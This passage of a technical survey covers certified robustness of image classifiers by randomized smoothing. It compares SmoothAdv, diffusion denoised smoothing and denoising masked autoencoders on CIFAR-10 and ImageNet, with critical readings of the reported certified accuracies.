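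Nobody can compute the average exactly, so SmoothAdv estimates it from $m$ noisy copies and uses the gradient of that estimate. When Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen's networks with one copy, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger with more copies, up to about 128. They also tried an estimate that needs no gradients from the network, but that attack was weak, probably because the estimate was too noisy.

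The training loop uses far fewer copies, between one and eight. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random noise patterns for each image.
2. Run $T$ steps of the attack on the image, using these patterns at every step to estimate the smoothed classifier's loss.
3. Add the same $m$ patterns to the attacked image.
4. Update the network's weights on the resulting $m$ noisy copies, with the image's original label.

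Salman and colleagues reused the noise patterns because they expected this to make the attack more stable. They also raised the attack limit from zero over the first ten epochs. The method takes a lot of computation. With eight copies and ten steps, the attack alone runs the network forwards and backwards 80 times per image, and training took up to a few days on one graphics processor.

With one noisy copy, the two objectives are identical because there is nothing to average. Even then, SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy overall than training on PGD examples of the base classifier, with or without noise added afterwards. Its advantage therefore can't come only from the order in which the logarithm and the average are taken. Attacking the same noisy copy that the network then learns from probably also helps.

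After training, Salman and colleagues certified the smoothed classifier with Cohen's CERTIFY procedure, whose guarantee does not depend on how well the training attack worked. Their networks' certified accuracy was higher than the empirical accuracy of Cohen's networks under the SmoothAdv attack, so their networks must be more robust than Cohen's, not just easier to certify.

### Adding pretraining and pseudo-labels

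Salman and colleagues then added extra data to SmoothAdv in three ways, all with CIFAR-10 as the final task.

They followed Hendrycks and colleagues in pretraining on ImageNet32, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. They trained 16 networks on it with SmoothAdv, one for each combination of four noise levels (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and four attack limits (0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0). They then replaced each network's 1,000-class last layer with a new ten-class layer and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, again with SmoothAdv.

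For self-training, they used the 500,000 images and pseudo-labels of Carmon and colleagues. At each step they picked a labelled or pseudo-labelled batch at random and ran SmoothAdv on it. They multiplied the loss on pseudo-labelled batches by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

To combine pretraining and unlabelled data, they fine-tuned the networks pretrained on ImageNet32 for 30 epochs on both labelled and pseudo-labelled batches. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four l2 radii.

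| Training method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 16% |
| SmoothAdv with pretraining | 80% | 62% | 38% | 16% |
| SmoothAdv with unlabelled data | 80% | 63% | 40% | 17% |
| SmoothAdv with both | 81% | 63% | 37% | 16% |

Most of the improvement over Cohen's networks comes from SmoothAdv itself, which adds 12 to 16 points at these radii. The gain at 2.25 may be smaller, because an appendix to the same paper lists 8% for Cohen's method there instead of 4%. Pretraining or unlabelled data adds another 7 points at a radius of 0.25 and 4 or 5 at 0.5. At 1.0 and above, neither adds more than 2 points.

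Combining pretraining with unlabelled data raises certified accuracy by at most one point over the better of the two alone, and at a radius of 1.0 the combination does worse than either. If the separate gains had added up, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 would have been 87% instead of 81%. The two seem to be largely interchangeable here, as they were in adversarial training when labels were plentiful.

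At larger radii, unlabelled data improved accuracy on unaltered images (standard accuracy) without lowering certified accuracy, a benefit the table doesn't show. At a radius of 1.25, the best SmoothAdv network had a certified accuracy of 33% and a standard accuracy of 53%. With unlabelled data, the figures were 34% and 62%. Pretraining barely changed either figure, giving 34% and 54%.

### The best of how many networks?

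Each row of the table combines results from more than one network, because Salman and colleagues trained many networks with each method and reported the best one at each radius. A network trained and certified at a noise level of 0.12 cannot certify any input at a radius of 0.5, because the number of samples limits its certified radius to about 0.46. One SmoothAdv network that reached 16% at a radius of 2.25 had only 42% at 0.25, compared with 73% in the table.

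The methods also had different numbers of attempts. Each count below is the number of combinations of settings that the paper describes.

| Training method | Combinations of settings |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 4 |
| SmoothAdv | 640, with results published for about 350 |
| SmoothAdv with pretraining | 320 |
| SmoothAdv with unlabelled data | 240 |
| SmoothAdv with both | 80, or 240 if the pseudo-label weight also varied |

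The best of several hundred networks will look slightly better than it is, especially when the same test images are used to both select and evaluate it. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Results also vary between training runs, and three of the published SmoothAdv runs failed, ending at about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Differences of one or two points between the rows are therefore too small to interpret, including the apparent loss from using both methods at a radius of 1.0. The 7-point gains at 0.25 are too large for these effects to explain, particularly since the methods with extra data had fewer attempts than SmoothAdv alone.

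The choice of noise levels also explains why two published tables differ. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, list SmoothAdv with extra data at 74.9% for a radius of 0.25, where the original table has 80%. They compared methods only at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which excludes the networks that Salman and colleagues had trained at 0.12. Those networks are the best at a radius of 0.25, because weak noise hides less of the image and still allows a large enough radius. They can't contribute at larger radii, where the two tables agree after rounding.

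| SmoothAdv, three noise levels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| With extra data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Gain in points | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The original figure of 80% is valid for someone who cares only about a radius of 0.25, but comparing it with the results of a method that nobody tried at a noise level of 0.12 would be misleading. The gain from extra data is about the same in both comparisons and falls steadily as the radius grows.

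### Why do the gains shrink at larger radii?

The gains from extra data seem to shrink because of higher noise rather than the larger radius itself. Carmon and colleagues kept the noise level at 0.25, and their gains tended to be larger at larger radii. On SVHN, for example, the unlabelled images added 3.1 points at a radius of 0 and 4.5 at a radius of 0.555. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, larger radii also required more noise. Certifying a radius of 1.0 required a noise level of at least 0.5, and a radius of 2.25 required a noise level of 1.0.

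Lost image detail does not seem to be what held back the networks at a radius of 1.0, though strong noise might hide so much of each image that more examples can't help. At a noise level of 1.0, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 55, and some of the original detail is impossible to recover. But Carlini and colleagues list a system built from large pretrained models that has a standard accuracy of 77% with enough noise to certify a radius of 1.0, while the SmoothAdv networks chosen for that radius had 51% to 62%. The comparison is rough, because SmoothAdv gives up standard accuracy for robustness, and the pretrained system's certified accuracy at that radius was lower than SmoothAdv's, at 32%. Still, it shows that images with this much noise contain more usable information than the SmoothAdv networks extracted.

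The network may also have been too small. Extra data helps a network that fits its training images well but does worse on new ones. A network that can't classify its noisy training images would gain little from more of them. Salman and colleagues used the same architecture, ResNet-110, for every CIFAR-10 network, so this explanation can't be tested with their results. Carmon and colleagues gained about 2 points by moving from ResNet-110 to a larger network, but only at a noise level of 0.25 and without unlabelled data.

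Poor pseudo-labels are unlikely to be why the gains shrank. The labelling network was given clean images, so its labels were equally accurate at every noise level. The gains from pretraining, which doesn't use pseudo-labels, shrank in the same way.

Part of the explanation may be that the networks trained with unlabelled data faced a weaker attack during training. Salman and colleagues used one noisy copy of each image for these networks, but up to eight for networks trained with SmoothAdv alone, and found that more copies tend to raise certified accuracy. Their published results allow a fairer comparison with networks that also used one copy.

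| Radius | Best SmoothAdv network with one copy | With unlabelled data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 1.0 | 36% | 40% | 4 points |
| 1.5 | 28% | 29% | 1 point |

In this comparison, unlabelled data helps more at every radius except the largest, where the gain could still be due to chance. The gains still shrink as the radius grows, so the weaker attack isn't the main reason they shrink.

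It also does not explain why using both methods adds so little, because the networks that used unlabelled data without pretraining were trained with one copy too. Pretraining and unlabelled images may teach the network much the same thing, namely what ordinary photographs look like under noise. Or 30 epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate may have been too few to learn much from 500,000 new images. Salman and colleagues did not vary the length of fine-tuning, so their results fit both explanations.

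They also left out two comparisons that would show what the extra data does without SmoothAdv. They did not pretrain a network on ImageNet32 with noise alone, so the benefit of pretraining might depend on running the attack in both stages. They also did not add unlabelled images to Cohen's original training method. The experiment by Carmon and colleagues partly provides the second comparison, because their loss involves no attack. Its gain of 5.2 points at a radius of 0.435 is close to the 5 points that unlabelled data added to SmoothAdv at 0.5, so at small radii unlabelled images seem to help about equally with and without an attack in training. Neither group tested extra data on ImageNet, where SmoothAdv alone had raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

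## Can off-the-shelf pretrained models be certified without retraining?

SmoothAdv and stability training both require training a base classifier to handle noisy images, but many people would rather keep the classifier they already have. A company that sells image classification online may not want to maintain a second, robust model, and its customers cannot retrain a model they can only query. An ordinary classifier fails on noisy images, so smoothing it yields almost no certificates, but another model can remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

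### Two networks as one base classifier

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, placed a noise-removing network, the denoiser $D$, in front of a pretrained classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$. The smoothed classifier is then

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f_{\text{clf}}(D(x+\varepsilon)) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the certificate needs no new proof. The noise is added before the denoiser, so the votes already reflect the denoiser's mistakes. Even an attacker who knows both networks in full cannot change the smoothed classifier's prediction within the certified radius. A poor denoiser leads to smaller radii and more abstentions, but not to false certificates. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed combination of denoiser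 and classifier, and the classifier on its own is as easy to fool as before.

The denoiser also has an easier task than in uncertified purification, because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added rather than the attacker's change itself.

Salman, Sun and colleagues trained their denoisers with two losses. The first is the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, which needs only unlabelled images. The second penalizes the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image differs from its prediction on the clean one. The clean prediction serves as a pseudo-label, so this loss needs no human labels either. It gave better certificates on CIFAR-10, but it requires the classifier's gradients. When they could only query the classifier, they trained the denoiser against other networks, and it transferred fairly well. The table gives certified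 accuracy.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| With denoiser, classifier can only be queried | 31% | 12% | 45% | 13% |
| With denoiser, gradients available | 33% | 14% | 56% | 19% |
| Trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 59% | 21% |

The denoiser made it possible to certify a classifier without changing it, and the group applied the method to four commercial image services. But on ImageNet, the method performed far worse than training the classifier on noisy images.

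### Matching a diffusion model to the noise

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. Their method, diffusion denoised smoothing, trains nothing at all. The only obstacle is that the two techniques add noise differently. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and produces $x+\varepsilon$, while a diffusion model learns from images that have also been scaled down, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$. Multiplying the smoothing input by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ makes its noise variance $\bar\alpha_t\sigma^2$. This equals the required $1-\bar\alpha_t$ when

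$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The whole method is short:

1. Find the step $t$ whose $\bar\alpha_t$ satisfies this equation.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ to get $x_t$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the noise, and solve for the clean image: $\hat x = \big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g_\phi(x_t,t)\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
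4. Classify $\hat x$ with the pretrained classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for thousands of noisy copies, and pass the votes to Cohen's CERTIFY procedure.

Noise of $\sigma=0.5$ on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes noise of 1.0 in these diffusion models, because they use values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. This makes $\bar\alpha_t$ equal to $1/(1+1)=0.5$, which is about halfway from a clean image to pure noise in the cosine schedule that Carlini and colleagues give as an example. A pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.6 on the wider scale. If the noise adds 0.7 on that scale, the noisy value is 1.3, which is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$ to give the diffusion model's input, 0.92. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $\sigma=1.0$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.8 and 0.2. One diffusion model can therefore handle every noise level, whereas Salman, Sun and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for each.

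Training a diffusion model to remove many levels of noise also makes it better at removing each one. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different sets of noise levels and measured how often a classifier recognized the denoised images. At $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% for the model trained on that level alone, 68.1% for the one trained on three levels, and 72.3% for the one trained on the full range. Training on many levels may explain much of the improvement over the custom denoisers of 2020.

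### Why denoise only once?

When a diffusion model generates a picture, each of its many steps estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. Diffusion denoised smoothing stops at the first estimate, which is blurry because it is roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy.

That first estimate uses all the information the noisy copy contains about the original. Later steps add fresh noise unrelated to the original, which can only destroy information. The model fills the gaps with plausible detail, which researchers call hallucination. In examples at $\sigma=1.0$, one step gave blurred but mostly faithful pictures, while the full process gave sharp pictures that sometimes showed something else. The denoiser in the full process is in effect doing part of the classification.

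The drop in accuracy seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no noise during sampling and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At $\sigma=1.0$ on CIFAR-10, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a vision transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%. They did not certify this version. Certifying it would have taken about 35 times as many runs of the diffusion model.

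A random multi-step denoising process can also help if the system runs it several times and takes a vote. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) compared one-step denoising on ImageNet with DensePure, which uses this kind of voting. At a radius of 0.5, one-step denoising had a certified accuracy of 61.0%, while DensePure had 57.0% with one run per noisy copy and 64.6% with five. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify a long denoising process differently. They treat each step as differentially private, meaning that a small change to the input can only slightly shift the distribution of its output, and add up these limits over all the steps. This lets the denoising adapt to the image, and they report better standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

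### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% standard accuracy. The second row of the table gives the best earlier result at each radius among methods that train the base classifier to handle noise.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
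| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best trained method | 57.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

At a radius of 0.5, the combination of pretrained models, used without retraining, led by 14 points. It also classified 82.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 66% to 68% for the trained methods that reached 57% at that radius. Its lead was gone by a radius of 1.5, and at 3.0 it was 10 points behind.

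Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model hallucinates. A large radius requires strong noise, and from a very noisy copy the model may reconstruct an object of the wrong class. However, part of the gap at a radius of 3.0 comes from sampling. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$, while the trained methods used 100,000. To certify a radius of 3.0 at $\sigma=1.0$, their system could misclassify at most 3 of its 10,000 copies, or 0.03%. With 100,000 copies, it could misclassify about 100, or 0.1%.

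### How much comes from the classifier's pretraining?

The ImageNet comparison is uneven because BEiT had learned from a much larger collection of images, and the trained methods typically used a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters. When Lei and colleagues repeated diffusion denoised smoothing with a smaller classifier of 81.35% standard accuracy, they got the 61.0% quoted above instead of 71.1%. That is only four points above the best trained method, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 test images.

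Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tested the same idea on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with small convolutional classifiers and no extra data. At a radius of 0.25, diffusion denoised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 37.3% for Cohen's training on noisy images. Most of the 14-point gain on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the large pretrained classifier, which the denoiser makes usable on noisy images.

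On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tested two classifiers with the same diffusion model, trained only on that dataset. One was a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. The other was a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images.

| Base classifier | Other images in training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
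|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | no | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | yes | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Denoiser and Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | no | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser and transformer | yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

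The fine-tuned transformer beat SmoothAdv with extra data by 4.4 points at a radius of 0.25 and lost to it by 4.1 points at 1.0. Before fine-tuning, the transformer was 5 to 7 points better than the Wide-ResNet at every radius. Afterwards, it led by 2.6 points at 0.25 and was slightly behind at 0.75 and 1.0. Pretraining seems to have helped mainly by making the classifier more tolerant of blurry, denoised images, and brief fine-tuning can teach the same tolerance. The transformer still had higher standard accuracy, at 91.2% compared with 85.9%. It is also larger and has a different architecture, so these differences may not all come from pretraining.

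A diffusion model can also improve certified accuracy without any new images. With one, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet beat SmoothAdv trained without extra data by 9.3 points at a radius of 0.25, although both learned from the same 50,000 photographs.

### The shift between denoised and real images

A classifier trained on real photographs receives slightly different pictures from the denoiser. This is a covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it gets in use. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced it to errors in the predicted noise. If the true noise is $z$ and the prediction is $\hat z$, substituting them into the formula for the denoised image gives

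$$\hat x = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(z-\hat z).$$

The prediction error is multiplied by the noise level $\sigma$, so the same error has four times the effect at $\sigma=1.0$ as at $\sigma=0.25$. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise.

Fine-tuning on denoised images reduces the harm, but random noise rarely produces the worst cases, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for them. For each training image, they add random noise, denoise the result, and calculate how the classifier's loss depends on the noise. They then shift the noise in the direction that raises the loss, denoise again, and train the classifier on the new image. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attack alters the noise instead of the original image.

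Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.0% to 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at 1.0, but made no difference at 0.25. These improvements are more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies, because the ordinary fine-tuning baseline reached 42.8% at a radius of 1.0 on 500 test images, while Carlini and colleagues got about 36% with larger classifiers on all 10,000. The smaller test set may have been easier, or the training may have differed.

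Some denoised images no longer show the original object, and training the classifier on them with the original label could teach it false associations. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) filters out such images. The method makes several denoised copies of each training image and keeps only those the classifier still labels correctly. If there are none, it keeps the copy with the highest score for the correct class. If all the copies are labelled correctly, it adds an adversarial loss.

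The selection rule is partly circular because it relies on the classifier, which can fail on a picture that still shows the right object. Jang and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the selection as the classifier improves. In a CIFAR-10 test at $\sigma=1.0$, their method had a certified accuracy of 32.5% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 28.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, but standard accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.1%. When they applied the adversarial loss to every image, accuracy fell to about 11%, close to chance.

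Fine-tuning on ImageNet changed only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of a classifier less than a third the size of BEiT-large. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.9%, close to Carlini's result, but at a radius of 2.0 it rose from 29.5% to 39.4%. Much of the earlier weakness at large radii therefore came from the mismatch between denoiser and classifier, which light fine-tuning can correct.

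### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. Some models take a class label as an extra input and remove noise from a picture of a cat more accurately when the label is "cat". A diffusion classifier tries every label and chooses the one with the smallest reconstruction error. If $h(x_t,t,y)$ is the clean image that the model predicts from the noisy image $x_t$ and label $y$, the probability of each class is

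$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_t,t,y)-x\|_2^2\Big),$$

up to a constant scaling inside the exponential, with $w_t$ as the weight of each noise level. This follows from Bayes' theorem with all classes equally likely, because the weighted error approximates how improbable the image is for a given class.

Chen, Dong and colleagues proved that these probabilities can change only gradually with the image, which gives a certificate without smoothing. This certificate is weak because its radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156. For larger radii they combined the diffusion classifier with randomized smoothing. But smoothing gives the classifier noisy images, and the formula needs the clean $x$. Their best version first denoises the noisy image once, without a label. It then adds more noise to the noisy image, predicts the clean image with each label in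 turn, and compares these predictions with the first denoised image.

On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1.0, with a standard accuracy of 91.2%. A single generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 did better at all three radii than the fine-tuned system with a pretrained transformer, although Chen, Dong and colleagues tested only 512 images.

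### Beyond classification

Many applications need more than a class label. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured how denoising unaltered images affects performance on four tasks that use DINOv2 features. They passed each image through a diffusion model once, without voting or certifying. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to each object, and retrieval finds other pictures of the same building. The figures are for the largest DINOv2 model they tested.

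| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct areas | 76.9% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Retrieval, average precision | 88.9% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Low noise did almost no harm, but it would allow only tiny certified radii. High noise raised the depth error by 57% and sometimes erased objects from the segmentation. Using larger DINOv2 models did not noticeably reduce the damage. Fine-tuning on denoised images had recovered much of the lost accuracy in classification, but the group did not do this here, so these losses may be partly avoidable.

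### Computation and the best certified results

Carlini's method moves computation from training to certification. Lei and colleagues timed it on one graphics processor. Certifying an ImageNet image took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies. A network trained on noisy images took 1 minute 20 seconds with 100,000, so each copy takes about 29 times as long with the diffusion model. DensePure with five runs took 52 minutes per image.

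Diffusion classifiers are slower still, because they run the network for every class and many noise levels. Chen, Dong and colleagues report that their best CIFAR-10 result needs $10^9$ network runs per image, though 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 classes multiply to $10^8$. Even $10^8$ runs would take about 34 hours per image at the 825 runs per second that Carlini and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 system. Using the same noise for every class makes the comparison between classes steadier, so ordinary classification needs far fewer noise levels.

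*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic certificates, argues that a failure rate of even 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering that rate would take a still larger number of noisy copies.

Certifying one image takes nearly four minutes, so all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 134 days on one processor. Researchers therefore test small samples. The table compares the leading systems that use a diffusion model.

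| System | Test images | Lower radius | Higher radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | **0.5** | **2.0** |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.9% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 40% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | **0.25** | **1.0** |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 79.3% | 35.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | 10,000 | 80.3% | 39.9% |
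| Chen, Dong and colleagues | 512 | 82.2% | 38.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 500 | 69.6% | 46.6% |

The 74% was measured on 100 test images, so its standard error is more than four points, which is too large to show that it beats 71.9%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has barely changed since 2022, but it has clearly improved at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues' figures are the most reliable of the later ones because they cover the whole test set. Their 39.9% at a radius of 1.0 is almost the same as the 39.6% that SmoothAdv reached with extra data in 2019.

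## Does pretraining on noisy images give better certificates?

Diffusion denoised smoothing runs two large networks on every noisy copy of an image, one to remove the noise and one to classify the result. A single network can do both jobs if it learns to handle noise during pretraining. On ImageNet, this approach has matched or beaten the two-network method with much less computation per certificate. But when the network also trains on noisy images after pretraining, pretraining on noisy images seems to add little.

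### Denoising masked autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an input into a list of features and then reconstructs the input from them. A masked autoencoder receives only part of an image and has to fill in the rest, so it learns what objects look like without labels. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, added noise removal to this task. Their pretraining works as follows:

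1. Add Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$ to an image.
2. Divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and hide a random 75% of them.
3. Pass the visible patches through the encoder, a vision transformer, to get features.
4. Pass the features to a smaller network, the decoder, which reconstructs the whole clean image.
5. Update both networks to reduce the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original.

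The small decoder forces the encoder to do most of the work. After pretraining, the group discarded the decoder, added a classification layer and fine-tuned the network on labelled noisy images. Let $F(x+\varepsilon)$ be the class probabilities for one noisy copy and $\bar F(x)$ their average over the noise. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[L(F(x+\varepsilon),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon))\big]+\mu\,H(\bar F(x)).$$

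The first term trains the network to predict the correct label. The second, called consistency regularization, penalizes the network when its predictions on noisy copies of an image differ from their average. The third, the entropy $H$, is small when the average prediction is confident. Cohen's certificate applies unchanged to the smoothed version of the trained network.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of Carlini and colleagues' system. Both groups tested 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

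| System | Parameters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT-large | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, base | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, large | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

The base network has a tenth of the parameters and does better at every radius from 1.0 upwards. The large network is ahead at every radius, by as much as 15.6 points at 1.5. Its pretraining also used fewer images, only the 1.28 million photographs in the standard ImageNet training set.

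Much of this lead arises because Carlini's group did not fine-tune their ImageNet classifier on denoised images. Jang and colleagues later did so and came within about two points of the large autoencoder at radii of 0.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither approach is clearly better at these two radii.

### How much does the noise in pretraining add?

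To isolate the effect of noise, Wu, Ye and colleagues compared their base network with a masked autoencoder pretrained without it. They fine-tuned both on noisy ImageNet images with $\sigma=0.5$, with and without the second and third terms of the loss.

| Noise in pretraining | Fine-tuning loss | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Label term only | 72.2% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 37.7% |
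| Yes | Label term only | 72.6% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| No | All three terms | 72.0% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
| Yes | All three terms | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Noise in pretraining added 0.4 to 2.0 points. The extra terms in the fine-tuning loss added more than 4 points at a radius of 1.0 and about 8 at 1.5. Even without noise in pretraining, the base network with the full loss did better than Carlini's system at both radii. Most of the method's advantage over that system must therefore come from parts other than the noise, such as masked pretraining and the fine-tuning loss.

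The pretraining noise mattered far more when the group froze the encoder and trained only a linear classification layer on its features. At $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 13.3% without the noise and 45.3% with it. Pretraining on noisy images makes the features more tolerant of noise, but 100 epochs of fine-tuning on noisy images can teach most of that tolerance. The fine-tuning comparison may slightly understate the benefit, because the pretraining noise was only half as strong as the noise used later.

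### Linking neighbouring noise levels

Lei and colleagues trained a network to tolerate noise using contrastive learning instead of reconstruction. Their method trains the network to give similar features to two views of an image that carry the same noise pattern at neighbouring strengths. Over many strengths, these small steps connect a very noisy image to the clean one. Matching noisy images directly to clean ones worked less well in their tests. A second, standard contrastive loss on clean images keeps the network from learning trivial features. They then fine-tuned the network with labels, using a loss much like the one above.

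The pretraining seems necessary for this fine-tuning to work well. Training a vision transformer from scratch with the fine-tuning loss proved difficult, whereas the pretrained network learned smoothly.

On ImageNet, the largest network from Lei's group, with 177 million parameters, had a certified accuracy of 64.0% at a radius of 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0. The group describes its results as state of the art, but its comparison leaves out the denoising masked autoencoder. The base version of that autoencoder has half as many parameters and did better at all three radii, although the groups used different test images.

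### Fine-tuning on clean images alone

Both methods still need noisy images during fine-tuning. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to tolerate noise in pretraining and keep that ability through ordinary fine-tuning on a new task. They pretrained a ResNet-152 on shrunken ImageNet photographs, adding noise at a strength drawn at random from a set that included zero, so the network also learned from clean images. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

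In the table, "noisy" means a fixed noise level of 0.25. The third column gives the accuracy of the base classifier on unaltered images, without smoothing.

| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | Base classifier, no noise | Certified accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% | 10.1% |
| Clean | Noisy | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% | 21.6% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% | 72.6% |
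| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% | 71.4% |

Mixed pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning scored within about a percentage point of training with noise in both stages. One epoch of clean fine-tuning was enough to reach 65.9%.

Full fine-tuning on clean images destroyed most of the robustness gained from pretraining only on noisy images. The pretrained features were good, because certified accuracy was 65.9% when Qiu's group froze them and trained only the last layer on clean images. The group explain that a network pretrained only on noisy images has to change a lot to suit clean ones, and loses its noise tolerance as it does. After mixed pretraining, the network needs only small adjustments because it has already been trained on clean images.

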